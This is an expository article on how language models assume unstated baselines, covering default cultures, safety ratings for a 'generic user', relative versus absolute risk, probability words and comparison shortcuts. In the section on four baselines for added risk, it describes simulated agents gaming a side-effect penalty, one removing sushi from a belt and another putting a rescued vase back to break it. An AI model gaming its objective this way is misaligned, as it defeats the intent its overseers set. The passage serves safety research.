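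The most common kind of American answer, found in 17.5% of responses, was an unnecessary addition to the right local answer. For example, the model answered a question in Korean about the international dialling code with both +82 and +1. In 6.5% of responses, the American answer replaced the local one. Only 1.4% of responses in this test clearly used America or English as a reference point, by drawing an explicit contrast such as describing Spanish verb forms "as a comparison" with English ones.

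A model's defaults may not all fit one imagined person. In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) showed models a picture, such as one of a thermometer, after a conversation containing hints of varying strength about which of ten countries the user was from, such as the name of a shop. Without hints, the models usually declined to guess the country, but when they did guess, they most often named the United States. Yet they preferred metric units, which Americans mostly don't use, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave every price in dollars.

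The models also failed to use what they could infer about the user. After a single hint, they could name the user's country about 80% of the time, but their choice of units improved much more slowly. Telling them to infer the user's background before answering closed most of the gap in the larger models.

Besides units of measurement, Miao and colleagues tested words that come closer to being standards of comparison. The models described a quantity in a picture as "few", "some", "half", "most" or "almost all", or a time as "morning", "afternoon" and so on. Calling a quantity "few" means applying a threshold, which people in different countries may place differently. Adding "I am from..." to an otherwise neutral conversation changed between 3% and 9% of these answers on average, depending on the model. The differences between countries were too small to show which country's usage each model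 followed by default. There were also no human answers for comparison, so it is unclear whether 3% is too few changes or about right.

The clearest evidence of a default culture comes from *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026). They wrote 9,261 situations based on published descriptions of social norms in 75 countries. In one, a guest hands a wrapped present to the host of a birthday party. In Indonesia, the host should put it aside and open it later. Three open models with 8 to 27 billion parameters gave free-form advice, and two other models judged whether the advice matched the local norm.

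When the prompt named no country, the advice matched the norms of five English-speaking countries 22 to 26 percentage points more often than those of the other 70. Naming the country reduced this gap to between 7 and 9 points. The researchers also compared each model's internal state just before it answered, with and without the country in the prompt. Naming the United States changed this internal state least in all three models, as would be expected if they already assumed that country. The models only gave advice, so the result describes a default answer. It doesn't show whether they would use the same norms as a standard for judging behaviour rude or generous, as people do.

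A similar comparison could reveal a model's default standard. A researcher could ask "Is this rent high?" for a range of rents without naming a place, and find the rent at which the model's answer switches to "yes". Repeating the question with named cities and countries would show which of them have the same switch point.

### Safe for a generic user

Another way to study a default answer is to find out whom it suits. *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) does this by generating responses without context and then showing evaluators a context, such as the user's expertise, age group or economic situation. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar method to study the safety of advice.

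Researchers put 48 general questions about health and money to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. One was how to choose between paying off debt and investing. A judge, OpenAI's o3 model, rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once without a user profile and again with profiles of more and less vulnerable people. People with experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote the profiles. The models that gave the advice did not receive them, so the judge scored the same text each time.

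Without a profile, the advice scored about 5, or "safe". With the profile of a highly vulnerable user, it scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". For users with low vulnerability, the score was 5 to 6. For users with medium vulnerability, it fell to about 4 for health advice and hardly changed for financial advice.

Kempermann and colleagues say that evaluation without a profile "defaults to an implicit 'average user' baseline". But they also say they prompted the judge to assess safety for a generic user, so the experiment shows what that standard hides but can't show that the judge uses it by default. The prompt printed in their appendix is looser and refers only to "someone asking this question". That wording would have left the type of user open, but the experiment doesn't show which type the judge assumed. A direct test would add the profile of a typical person and check whether the scores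 matched those given without a profile.

The prompt with the profile also included an instruction to consider the user's "unique circumstances and vulnerabilities", which could lower scores by itself. The instruction can't fully explain the drop, because scores for the least vulnerable users didn't fall. A bigger weakness is that no doctors or financial advisers checked the judge's scores, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

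In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues included up to five facts about the user in the question so that the answering model could use them. For highly vulnerable users, the score rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score without a profile. The facts that professionals considered most relevant and those that users said they would mention had similar effects, mainly because the two lists were nearly the same.

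The profiles in both experiments were invented. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) applied the same scale to real conversations donated by 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. A newer judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored ChatGPT's health advice first without a profile, then with a summary of what the user had revealed in earlier conversations. The second scoring was possible for 5,657 conversations.

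The profile raised the share of conversations rated high-risk by 13 to 17 percentage points, for example from 29% to 44% in India. In each country, about a quarter of the conversations that had looked safe were now rated high-risk. Ratings of fitness advice changed the most. Fasting or heavy lifting may be fine for a healthy adult but dangerous for someone who had mentioned an ulcer or an operation months before.

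Some scores would change at random if the judge rated everything twice, but about as many should rise as fall. Here, roughly three times as many fell as rose. The scores come from a model and don't measure whether anyone was harmed. The users with enough history to build a profile had also already received riskier advice than the rest, so the figures don't apply to all health conversations.

### Asking, stating or answering several times

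An assistant that lacks a standard can ask for it, say which one it has assumed, or answer for several. Wang and Suresh recommend asking where the user lives when the rules depend on it. They also point out that frequent questions slow the conversation down and may be hardest on newcomers who don't yet know the local terms.

Whether a question is worth asking depends on the chance *p* that the assistant's guess is wrong, the loss *L* if it is, and the cost *c* of the question. Asking pays when

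$$p \times L > c$$

If a question takes the user 20 seconds to answer and a wrong guess would waste five minutes, asking is worthwhile when the guess would be wrong more than one time in 15. When a wrong guess could lead to a dangerous dose of a medicine, even a very small chance of error justifies asking. When the advice would be the same under every plausible standard, a wrong guess does no harm (*L* is zero), so the assistant should just answer.

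One question may not be enough, since even five facts about the user left a gap in Kempermann and colleagues' scores. But Shaikh and colleagues warn that clarifying questions can lead people to reveal sensitive information unintentionally. A stored profile saves the user from answering again, but it can also contain sensitive information. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella suggest keeping such profiles on the user's device, letting them expire or leaving them under the user's control.

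Answering for several standards at once avoids the questions, but the answer quickly gets longer as standards are added. Comparing cycling with driving for two ages of cyclist, on two kinds of road, and per mile, per hour and per trip would take 12 comparisons. The assistant also has to choose which standards to include, and that choice can reintroduce the old default. Mor-Lan and colleagues compared models before and after the training that teaches them to follow instructions. The trained models listed more countries' answers, and the more answers a model added, the more its bias towards American answers grew (a correlation of 0.95). Lists are most useful when there are only two or three plausible standards and the user can easily see which one applies to her.

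Stating the assumed standard is usually the easiest remedy. "Riskier than your usual ride on the canal path" is only six words longer than "riskier than usual", and it works for all three kinds of missing context. The woman can correct a wrong guess. Her brother can see that the comparison isn't about his own commute, even though he was never in the conversation to be asked. If the assistant has lost the agreement from March and writes "riskier than a typical cycle commute", she can tell that it is no longer comparing against the canal path.

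When a model states its standard, the user still has to notice it and know whether it fits. Someone new to a country may not realise that an answer gives another country's rules, even if this is stated in the first line. For a serious decision, the assistant should therefore also ask the user for context. Stating a standard helps only if the model actually used it.

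## Riskier than what: absolute, relative and counterfactual baselines

Official figures for Great Britain show how much riskier cycling is than driving, though the answer depends on the unit.

### Cycling and driving in numbers

In 2024, 82 cyclists died on British roads, according to the Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties in Great Britain* (2025). Cyclists rode 3.52 billion miles that year, so about 23 died per billion miles. The department also counted 692 deaths among car occupants, as reported in What Car?'s *Four road deaths a day in 2024* (2025). The department's *Road traffic estimates in Great Britain 2025* puts car traffic at 262.4 billion vehicle miles in 2025, up 2.5% on the year before. The 2024 total was therefore about 256 billion, or 2.7 deaths per billion vehicle miles. Per mile, cycling was almost nine times as deadly as travelling by car.

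Risk per hour and per trip also depends on speeds and distances. The table below uses round numbers for these, chosen only for illustration.

| Unit | Deaths among cyclists | Deaths among car occupants | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per billion miles | 23 | 2.7 | 8.6 |
| Per billion hours (10 mph by bicycle, 25 mph by car) | 233 | 68 | 3.4 |
| Per billion trips (3 miles by bicycle, 8 miles by car) | 70 | 22 | 3.2 |

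The gap shrinks by more than half but doesn't reverse. For a cyclist riding at 10 mph, cars would have to average 86 mph for the two risks per hour to be equal.

The right unit depends on the decision. A woman who lives three miles from work will travel three miles either way, so for her the ratio per trip is 8.6, the same as the ratio per mile. The 3.2 in the table compares short bicycle rides with longer drives, which isn't the choice she faces. The hourly figure would suit someone deciding whether to spend Sunday afternoon cycling or driving.

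If she commutes 220 days a year, she covers 1,320 miles. At the national rates, her chance of dying on the way is about 1 in 33,000 a year by bicycle and 1 in 280,000 by car. Among a million such commuters, cycling would cause about 27 more deaths a year than driving. Describing this difference as "nine times as deadly" leaves a very different impression from describing it as "27 more deaths per million".

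These figures are rough. The car rate counts passengers' deaths but not the miles they travel. If cars carried 1.5 people on average, the rate per person would fall to 1.8 and the ratio would rise to about 13. The ratio also changes from year to year. For 2025, road.cc, a cycling news site, reports 25 cyclist deaths per billion miles, and Road Safety GB's *Drop in road fatalities in 2025 welcome* gives a provisional count of 638 deaths among car occupants. Together, these figures would make the ratio about 10. Injuries are harder to compare than deaths because many are never reported to the police, and cyclists' injuries are among the most likely to be missed.

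A national average may also be the wrong baseline for her. Between 2020 and 2024, rural roads carried 31% of cycle traffic but accounted for 56% of cyclists' deaths, or about 45 deaths per billion miles, compared with 16 in urban areas. The choice of comparator matters too. Motorcyclists have the highest casualty rate per mile, according to the Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties Great Britain, annual report*, so an assistant could truthfully call the same ride "safer than going by motorcycle".

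"Riskier than before" also needs a unit. Cyclists' deaths rose from 100 in 2019 to 141 in 2020, but people cycled so much more in 2020 that deaths per billion miles fell slightly, from 28 to 27. On average, then, a mile of cycling was no more dangerous than the year before.

### What "doubles the risk" leaves out

An *absolute risk* is the chance that something happens to a person over some period, such as 1 in 33,000 a year. A *relative risk* is one absolute risk divided by another. If $p_0$ is the risk at the baseline and $p_1$ is the risk after a change, then

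$$\text{relative risk} = \frac{p_1}{p_0} \qquad\qquad \text{added risk} = p_1 - p_0 = p_0\left(\frac{p_1}{p_0} - 1\right)$$

Something that doubles a risk has a relative risk of 2, so the risk it adds is as large as the baseline. Doubling a risk of 1 in 10,000 adds one case among 10,000 people, while doubling a risk of 1 in 10 adds 1,000. A reader who knows only that the risk doubles can't tell these situations apart.

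In *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks*, Farmer, Freeman and colleagues (2026) tested what readers do when the baseline is missing. In March 2019, the BBC News website ran a story linking mushrooms to a lower risk of mild cognitive impairment, and randomly showed visitors one of two versions. One said that eating more than two portions a week lowered the risk by 50%. The other said that about 9 in 100 people who ate that much had the condition, compared with 19 in 100 of those who ate less than one portion. The researchers analysed 1,093 responses to a survey linked at the end of the story.

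In the survey, 189 readers of the "50%" version estimated the two absolute risks. Their median estimates were 17 and 9 in 100, close to the true 19 and 9. But 97% of them were individually wrong, with a median error of 11 points for the higher risk and 6 for the lower. Readers who had seen the absolute numbers and only had to recall them had a median error of zero.

Many of the 189 had understood the 50%. Among the 159 who estimated a fall in risk, the most common fall was by half. These people had applied the right ratio to their own guesses at the baseline, and the errors in those guesses roughly cancelled out across the group. Farmer and colleagues warn that the errors might not cancel out for a rare disease, because most people's guesses could be far too high.

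Readers also didn't seem to notice that anything was missing. They found the two versions equally interesting and easy to understand. Only those who had to estimate the absolute risks before rating the "50%" story found it harder to understand. The sample was older and better educated than the public, and had read to the end of the story, so ordinary readers may do worse.

The choice of format can affect decisions too. In an earlier study that Farmer and colleagues cite, 94% of doctors agreed that a drug was effective when they saw the relative fall in deaths, but only 68% agreed when they saw the same result expressed as a fall of 2 percentage points.

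Giving only the absolute risk isn't always best. The chance of a serious crash on any one drive is tiny, which could make a seat belt seem pointless even though wearing one takes almost no effort. For most questions, an assistant can give both the relative and the absolute risk, as in "about nine times as deadly per mile as driving, or roughly 27 extra deaths a year among a million people with your commute".

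### "Rare", "likely" and "high risk" in human use

Probability words don't specify a number, and people infer different ones from the same word depending on the event. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that people take a word to mean a higher probability when the event is common, and also when its consequences are worse, even if the events are equally common. For example, "possible" suggests a higher chance for deafness than for insomnia.

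One explanation for the second effect is politeness. A doctor who thinks deafness is quite likely may say "possible" to soften the news, and patients who expect this will assume the risk is higher than the word suggests. A speaker who means "possible" literally would then alarm them by accident.

"High risk" is even harder to convert into a number, because it can reflect both how probable something is and how bad it would be, and a reader can't recover either from the phrase. A 2% chance of a late train is low by almost any standard, while a 2% chance of dying in a routine operation is very high.

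Some professions have tried to fix the meanings of frequency words. European Commission guidelines reserve "common" for side effects that affect 1% to 10% of patients and "rare" for those that affect 0.01% to 0.1%. Lay people in earlier studies took "common" to mean 59% on average and "rare" to mean 10%. A plausible reason for the gap is that "common" in the guidelines means common *for a side effect*, while patients compare the side effect with events in general.

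### Probability words in language models

The lay averages come from *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities* (Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker, 2025), which used them to see whose meanings chatbots follow. In March 2025, the researchers asked ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0, Grok 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet what ten such words meant, in questions written as if by patients. The questions varied in how serious the condition was and how anxious the patient sounded.

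ChatGPT-4o gave no number in 94% of its replies, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave none in 31%. Refusals were more common when the condition was serious or the patient was anxious, which is when a patient may most want a number.

In a second experiment, the researchers instructed the models to give a number. They conclude that the models' numbers were closer to lay people's than to the official guidelines, but this depends on the word, the model and the method of comparison. For "common", Gemini 2.0 gave 66%, near the lay average, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 17%, much nearer the official limit of 10%. For "rare", the average across the four models was 4.2%. In absolute terms, that is closer to the top of the official range (0.1%) than to the lay average (10%). In relative terms, it is closer to the lay average, which is 2.4 times the models' figure, while the models' figure is 42 times the official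 one.

Newer models have been more orderly in simpler tests. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, gave 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, eleven probability expressions without a topic. On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people but assigned somewhat higher probabilities to most of them. The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51%, compared with 37% for people.

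If a model also uses the words with these meanings when it writes, readers will underestimate the chances it is describing. A patient who reads that side effects are "unlikely" would then feel safer than the model's estimate justifies. To check whether models use the words consistently in both directions, Petridis and colleagues gave each model a number, asked for a matching word, and asked in a separate query what number that word stood for. On average, GPT-5.5's answer was 4.5 points from the original number, and Claude Haiku 4.5's was 15 points away. A model that always answered 50 would be off by about 25, and four small models did worse than that.

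We can also judge a word's meaning by how often the statements it accompanies turn out to be true. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) scored models' answers using a table of what 115 expressions mean to people. For GPT-4o on one set of school maths problems, these scores were worse than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. They then developed a method that learns a value for each expression from a model's own record of right and wrong answers. This method suits expressions of confidence in an answer, but it wouldn't by itself settle what a model means by a "rare" side effect, because the relevant record there is how many patients have it.

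People shift their words when the stakes are higher. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested whether nine models do the same. The models received sets of simulated predictions and chose one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The same predictions appeared as forecasts about floods, cancer, a severe drug reaction, a bet, restaurants and the northern lights. The topic had almost no effect on GPT-5.4, which used one phrase for each level of probability and closely matched published expert ranges. The other models, most of them small, were less accurate, and the topic affected them in no consistent direction.

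The main score in this experiment could miss some shifts between topics, though, because it measures whether a model uses stronger phrases for higher probabilities within each topic separately. A model could score perfectly on both topics even if it called a 30% chance of cancer "likely" but, for restaurants, used the word only for chances above 70%. GPT-5.4 probably doesn't do this, given its one-phrase-per-level pattern, but the score alone can't rule it out for the other models.

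A fixed scale has the advantage that "unlikely" means the same thing in every answer, but GPT-5.4's readers probably don't read the word that way. If they raise their estimate when it describes something serious, they will overestimate the chance of cancer even though the model has used the word consistently. The easiest fix is for the assistant to put the number next to the word.

### Four baselines for added risk

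"This adds to your risk" requires a baseline, and the speaker's choice of baseline may not be obvious. In an invented case, a woman has a 4% chance of a stroke this year. Her condition is getting worse, so without treatment the chance will be 8% next year. Her doctor has prescribed drug A, which would bring next year's chance to 5%, while drug B would bring it to 3%. She asks an assistant how to take drug A. If the assistant didn't help, she would follow the leaflet and take the drug in the same way.

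| Baseline | Risk at the baseline | What taking drug A adds |
|---|---|---|
| Her present state | 4% | 1 point more |
| Doing nothing | 8% | 3 points less |
| The best alternative, drug B | 3% | 2 points more |
| What she would do without the assistant's help | 5% | no change |

All four rows are correct, but they apply to different questions. The first shows whether she will be at greater risk than she is now, but it would be a bad reason to refuse the drug, because staying as she is now isn't an option for next year. The second shows that drug A is better than no treatment. The third shows that she should ask her doctor about drug B. The fourth is about the assistant's answer. Explaining the leaflet does her no harm, but an assistant that only explained it would miss the chance to mention drug B.

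Researchers have met the same problem when designing AI agents that avoid unwanted side effects. In 2018, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind compared several baselines in small simulated worlds. An agent that is penalised for any difference from the starting state has a reason to prevent changes it did not cause. In one of their examples, sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a person who will eat it, and the agent takes the sushi off the belt to keep things as they were.

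Penalising the agent for differences from what would have happened if it had done nothing from the start solves that problem but creates another. Suppose the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off a belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so after collecting the reward, the agent can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and co-workers proposed comparing each action with doing nothing *at that moment*, given the agent's actions so far. Once the vase is safe, doing nothing leaves it safe, so breaking it no longer reduces the penalty.

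The stroke patient's "doing nothing" is ambiguous in the same way. Before she starts drug A, it means no treatment. A month later, it could mean never having started the drug or continuing to take it. If an assistant warns her about "the risk of changing nothing", she could understand the warning either way.

Even with an agreed baseline, comparing average risks can miss harm to individuals. Jonathan Richens, Rory Beard and Daniel Thompson illustrated this in *Counterfactual Harm* (2022) with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. The second cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have an 80% survival rate, but only the second treatment kills patients who would have lived without it. If it kills patients regardless of how their disease would have gone, half of the 20% would have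 survived untreated, which is 10% of all patients.

Their definition captures this by comparing outcomes person by person. In a simplified form, it is

$$\text{harm} = \text{average of } \max\big(0,\; U_{\text{default}} - U_{\text{action}}\big)$$

Here $U_{\text{action}}$ is how well things turn out for a person, and $U_{\text{default}}$ is how well they would have turned out for the same person under a default action. People who gain count as zero, so one patient's benefit can't cancel another's harm. Nobody observes both outcomes for the same patient, so $U_{\text{default}}$ has to come from a causal model.

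The definition still needs a default. If the default is no treatment, the first treatment harms nobody and the second harms 10% of patients. But suppose a hospital already gives everyone one of the two treatments, and that treatment is the default. Switching to the other would then do the same amount of harm in either direction. Because the treatments have equal death rates, as many patients would die only under the first as would die only under the second. The reason to prefer the first treatment therefore depends on using no treatment as the baseline.

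### What developers tell their models to weigh

Developers face the fourth baseline whenever a user asks for information that could be misused. In the January 2026 version of its constitution, which describes how Claude models should behave, Anthropic asks Claude to weigh factors that include the probability and severity of the harm and how much its help adds beyond what is freely available. Anthropic also recognizes that refusing has downsides, so it doesn't treat declining to answer as a risk-free default.

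Counterfactual impact is only one of several factors. The same document says that the potential harm from some tasks is severe enough that Claude should decline them even if only one user in a thousand, or in a million, could use them to hurt others.

The February 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, relied more on the type of content. It ruled out detailed, actionable steps for activities that could seriously harm people. It also allowed the model to transform some otherwise restricted material, for example by translating it, if the user had supplied it. That exception fits a counterfactual baseline because the user already has the material, though a translation could still give new information to a user who can't read the original.

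"Freely available" is a convenient baseline, but it isn't quite the right one. A method described in an obscure manual is available to everyone, but the assistant's help adds a great deal for a user who might never have found or understood it otherwise.

The counterfactual baseline also has a problem that philosophers call *pre-emption*. If a thief takes a bicycle a minute before another thief would have taken it, the owner is no worse off than he would have been, but the first thief has still wronged him. Similarly, if two companies' assistants would each answer a dangerous question, either company could say that its assistant's answer made no difference. Anthropic's list partly allows for this by including Claude's degree of responsibility for the harm as a separate factor.

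The baseline also changes as AI spreads. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much AI adds to the expected damage from nine kinds of cyberattack. Its baseline is attackers who make little or no use of AI, which suits measuring how much AI as a whole has changed the risk. A company deciding whether to release one more model might prefer to compare it with the tools attackers already have. If yearly damage were $100 million without AI, $200 million with existing tools and $220 million with the new model as well, the final figure would be 120% above the first baseline but only 10% above the second. Each release in a long series could therefore look acceptable against the second baseline while total damage kept growing.

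### When models rate risks lower than people do

*Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (Pinto, Labaki and Miani, 2026) compared five models, including ChatGPT 5 and Claude Opus 4.1, with 50 people who work in cybersecurity or information technology. Both groups read a fictional supplier's answers to 18 questions about its security, such as whether it kept an inventory of its software, and rated the risk from each answer on a scale from 0 (low) to 10 (high). The models' ratings averaged 1.94 and the professionals' averaged 3.60.

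The ratings were strongly correlated (0.81). The researchers conclude that the models consistently underestimated the risk. But the supplier was invented, so neither group's ratings can be checked against a record of breaches. The professionals' ratings also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2.44, which is larger than the gap between the two averages. ChatGPT 5's rating of 2.92 did not differ significantly from the less senior professionals' average of 3.12.

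Different standards for "high" could produce such a gap even if the professionals and the models agreed about the danger. The prompt did not specify what a 3 or a 7 meant, so a professional might use 4 for an ordinary supplier where the models might use 2. People also tend to avoid the ends of a scale, which would raise their ratings here because most of the supplier's answers were reassuring.

Yet the individual ratings suggest that standards can't be the whole explanation. The professionals gave almost the same rating to an inventory covering about 98% of the supplier's equipment (3.7) and to security training held once a year (3.8). The models averaged 1.2 for the inventory and 3.5 for the training. If the models had assessed the danger as the professionals did and merely used lower numbers throughout, their two ratings should also have been about equal. Instead, they seem to have treated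 the inventory as nearly perfect and the training as a real weakness.

The professionals may also have doubted what the supplier said. Someone who has seen many such questionnaires might suspect that a reported 98% is really 80%. That would be a reasonable difference in belief about the facts, but it has nothing to do with the standard for "high".

Murray and colleagues asked for quantities in real units, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, so different standards for "high" can't explain their results. Nine cybersecurity experts made estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the same while playing five invented experts. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but some of its quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. Because the estimates were multiplied together, the human experts'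 figure for the added risk was in places more than ten times the model's.

The model's estimates also didn't rise steadily with the AI's ability. Each question described a hypothetical AI by the hardest hacking task it could complete, and specified that it could also do all the easier tasks. A more capable AI should therefore never add less risk, but in some cases the model's estimate fell. The model may have based its estimates on how relevant the named task was to the attack, rather than on the general ability the task was meant to indicate. The researchers' ranking of the tasks by difficulty could also be wrong.

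A third possibility is that the results differ because the model judged each task in isolation, while the human experts saw all the task descriptions together. Murray and colleagues note that seeing them together may have encouraged the experts to give steadily rising numbers. Showing the model the full list in one prompt would test this.

In two of the nine scenarios, the model's estimates even implied that current AI *reduces* the risk. Part of the reason was its view that AI tools could get in the way of highly skilled attackers. The rest came from the way the researchers turned ranges into averages. For quantities, they used a distribution with the mean

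$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

where $a$ is the lowest value, $m$ the most likely and $b$ the highest. Suppose the baseline estimate for the number of attacks is most likely 10, but could be anywhere from 5 to 105. Its mean is 25. If the model then estimates 12 attacks with AI, within a narrow range from 8 to 16, the mean is 12. The most likely number has gone up, but the average has halved, because the model left out the small chance of a very large number. The model often did give narrower ranges than the baseline had, so some of the apparent fall reflects a change in how the two estimates were made.

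### A different belief or a different standard

To find out why a model's ratings are lower, a researcher can separate its estimate of the risk from the rating it gives that risk. She first asks the models and the professionals for both a rating from 0 to 10 and the chance that the supplier suffers a serious breach within a year. She then repeats this with new professionals and fresh model calls, but states the chance and likely cost of a breach in the question, so that everyone rates the same risk.

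Suppose the professionals average 3.6 and the models 1.9 in the original task, and 3.5 and 2.9 when the danger is stated. A gap of 0.6 remains even though everyone has the same numbers, which suggests a different standard. The other 1.1 points of the original gap would come mostly from different beliefs about the supplier. If stating the danger did not change the gap, a different standard would be the likelier explanation. The question has to state the cost of a breach, because otherwise the professionals might be imagining a more expensive one.

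Researchers could apply the same test to the lower safety scores that an AI judge gave after seeing a vulnerable user's profile. The profile may have changed the judge's estimate of the danger, its standard for "safe", or both.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If a model's estimates are wrong, it needs better information, and comparing its estimates with a record of real suppliers and their breaches could show how far off they are. Such a record can't show whether 4 is the right label for a 5% chance of a breach, because that depends on what the people using the scale want it to mean. They could settle it by writing down what each number stands for. Professionals may also have a good reason for a lower threshold, because a missed breach usually costs a company far more than an unnecessary check. Without information about those costs, a model could estimate the chance of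 a breach perfectly and still call too few suppliers risky.

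## Larger and better: judgements between named items

The question "Which river is longer, the Danube or the Nile?" names both items and the scale, so answering it doesn't require a threshold, as calling something "high risk" does. It has a true answer, and a model that knows both lengths only has to compare two numbers. Such questions are therefore a good way to check whether a model judges by the quantity it was asked about or by something else.

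### Comparing things whose sizes a model knows

*Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (Lehmann, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested ten open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on questions of this kind. The questions covered ten attributes, including the lengths of rivers, the populations of cities and the heat of chilli peppers. The researchers also asked each model for the values themselves, in separate prompts, to check whether its comparisons agreed with its own numbers.

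The models' comparisons often didn't match the numbers they gave for the items, and they would have been right considerably more often if they had compared those numbers. The smallest models did barely better than guessing. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B gave more accurate numbers than some much larger models but did poorly at comparing, so a lack of knowledge can't explain their mistakes.

The researchers identified three cues that influenced the answers instead: which item came first in the question, which was more popular (measured by page views), and which had a name more closely associated with words such as "longest". These cues are often right, since Everest is famous *because* it is the tallest mountain. To separate them from knowledge, the researchers selected questions in which each cue favoured the correct answer exactly half the time, independently of the others. They then calculated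 a risk ratio for each cue:

$$RR = \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{cue favours the right answer})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{cue favours the wrong answer})}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the cue makes no difference. Order had the largest effect of the three. Its ratio was almost 2 for Qwen3-1.7B, so that model was about twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position it tended to choose. The ratios were about 1.1 to 1.25 for popularity and about 1.05 to 1.15 for word association, in both small and large models. The same calculation for the model's own numbers gave a ratio of about 1.5 in the largest models.

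For the smallest models, a simple formula using only the three cues predicted their choices better than their own numerical estimates did. The 32-billion-parameter models relied more on their estimates when those were accurate or far apart. This is sensible because even rough estimates of length are enough to show that the Nile is longer than a short river.

Reasoning in writing raised the accuracy of the Qwen3 models by 5 to 9 percentage points. The rate at which their answers agreed with their own numbers rose by about the same amount, although a model that wrote down both numbers and compared them should agree almost every time. Lehmann and colleagues read a sample of the reasoning and found that the models had often chosen an answer first and then produced numbers to support it.

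The item being compared against is always clear in these questions, but the scale the model is using may not be. A model that calls the Nile longer than the Danube may be comparing their fame or their order in the sentence rather than their lengths. All ten models are small by current standards, and knowledge had more influence in the larger ones, so the best current models probably make fewer of these mistakes.

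### Quantities with units

A question such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" takes no knowledge of rivers or cities, but a model can still take a shortcut. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, tested seven open models on lengths and masses. The correct answer depends on the sign of

$$M = (\log r_1 - \log r_2) + (\log s_1 - \log s_2)$$

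where *r* is the number and *s* is the size of the unit. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the numbers contribute +1.96 and the units contribute −2 (in base-10 logarithms). The total is −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly larger. The models were usually right when *M* was far from zero, and their accuracy fell sharply when it was close.

To find out why, the researchers tried to predict how strongly a model preferred one answer to the other. For metric lengths and the model Qwen3-4B-Base, *M* explained 69% of the variation over all questions but only 2% among the close calls. Some drop is inevitable, because *M* hardly varies among close calls. But two crude cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, explained 82% over all questions and 76% among the close calls. So when comparing 110 centimetres with 1.2 metres, the model seems to have balanced the larger number against the larger unit without calculating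 precisely how much each should count.

Sasaki and colleagues also replaced parts of the model's internal state. Replacing the parts that tracked the differences in number and in unit changed the answer in the predicted way more reliably than replacing the parts that tracked each length on a common scale. This suggests that the model handles numbers and units separately. It doesn't show that the comparison is crude, because *M* is the sum of these two differences, so a model that calculated both precisely would always be right. The evidence for crude cues comes from the pattern of close calls. The researchers did not test reasoning models, which could convert the units in writing first.

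There is also evidence that models hold usable numbers for people and places. In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) found that birth years, death years and latitudes each lie in a *linear subspace* of a Llama model's internal state, meaning that a few weighted sums of the numbers in that state are enough to recover them. They then shifted the state along the most important direction while the model answered questions such as whether one footballer was born before another. For birth and death years, this changed the answer much more often than a shift in a random direction did. Two other models gave similar results for birth years.

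The effect was weak for latitude, but the model was right about only 56% of the latitude comparisons, so it may have had little usable information about latitude. The measure also counts any change of answer, whether or not making someone "younger" moved the answer the right way. The experiment therefore shows that the stored birth year influences the comparison, which is compatible with Lehmann and colleagues' finding that other cues can outweigh it.

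### How models learn to compare

Chan, Huang and colleagues trained small models from scratch to study where these shortcuts come from (*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, 2026). One question they asked the models was whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil is about 15 times larger, but France appears about three times as often in the training text. Early in training, the models picked whichever country they had seen more often. Later they picked by position in the question, and finally by true size.

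The models reached the last phase only if the training text included enough correct comparisons. When these made up 0.01% of the text, the models kept choosing by position. At 0.1% they went through all three phases, and at 1% they went straight from choosing by frequency to choosing by true size. When the researchers trained models on text that mentioned countries about equally often, the frequency phase was much weaker, which is good evidence that differences in how often countries are mentioned cause this phase.

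The same order appeared in OLMo-2, a family of open models whose developers published versions from throughout training. On country size, the models with 1 and 7 billion parameters did not reach the last phase during the main stage of training. The 13-billion-parameter model reached it after about a trillion tokens (pieces of text), and the 32-billion-parameter model after about 400 billion.

In the earliest published version of the 32-billion model, frequency was the best predictor for 15 of 18 kinds of question. These included eight of the nine that asked for the *smaller* item, where the more familiar name is usually wrong. So at that stage the model was giving the more familiar name whichever way the question was put, rather than using familiarity as a clue to size.

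### "More", "less" and "equal" in the question

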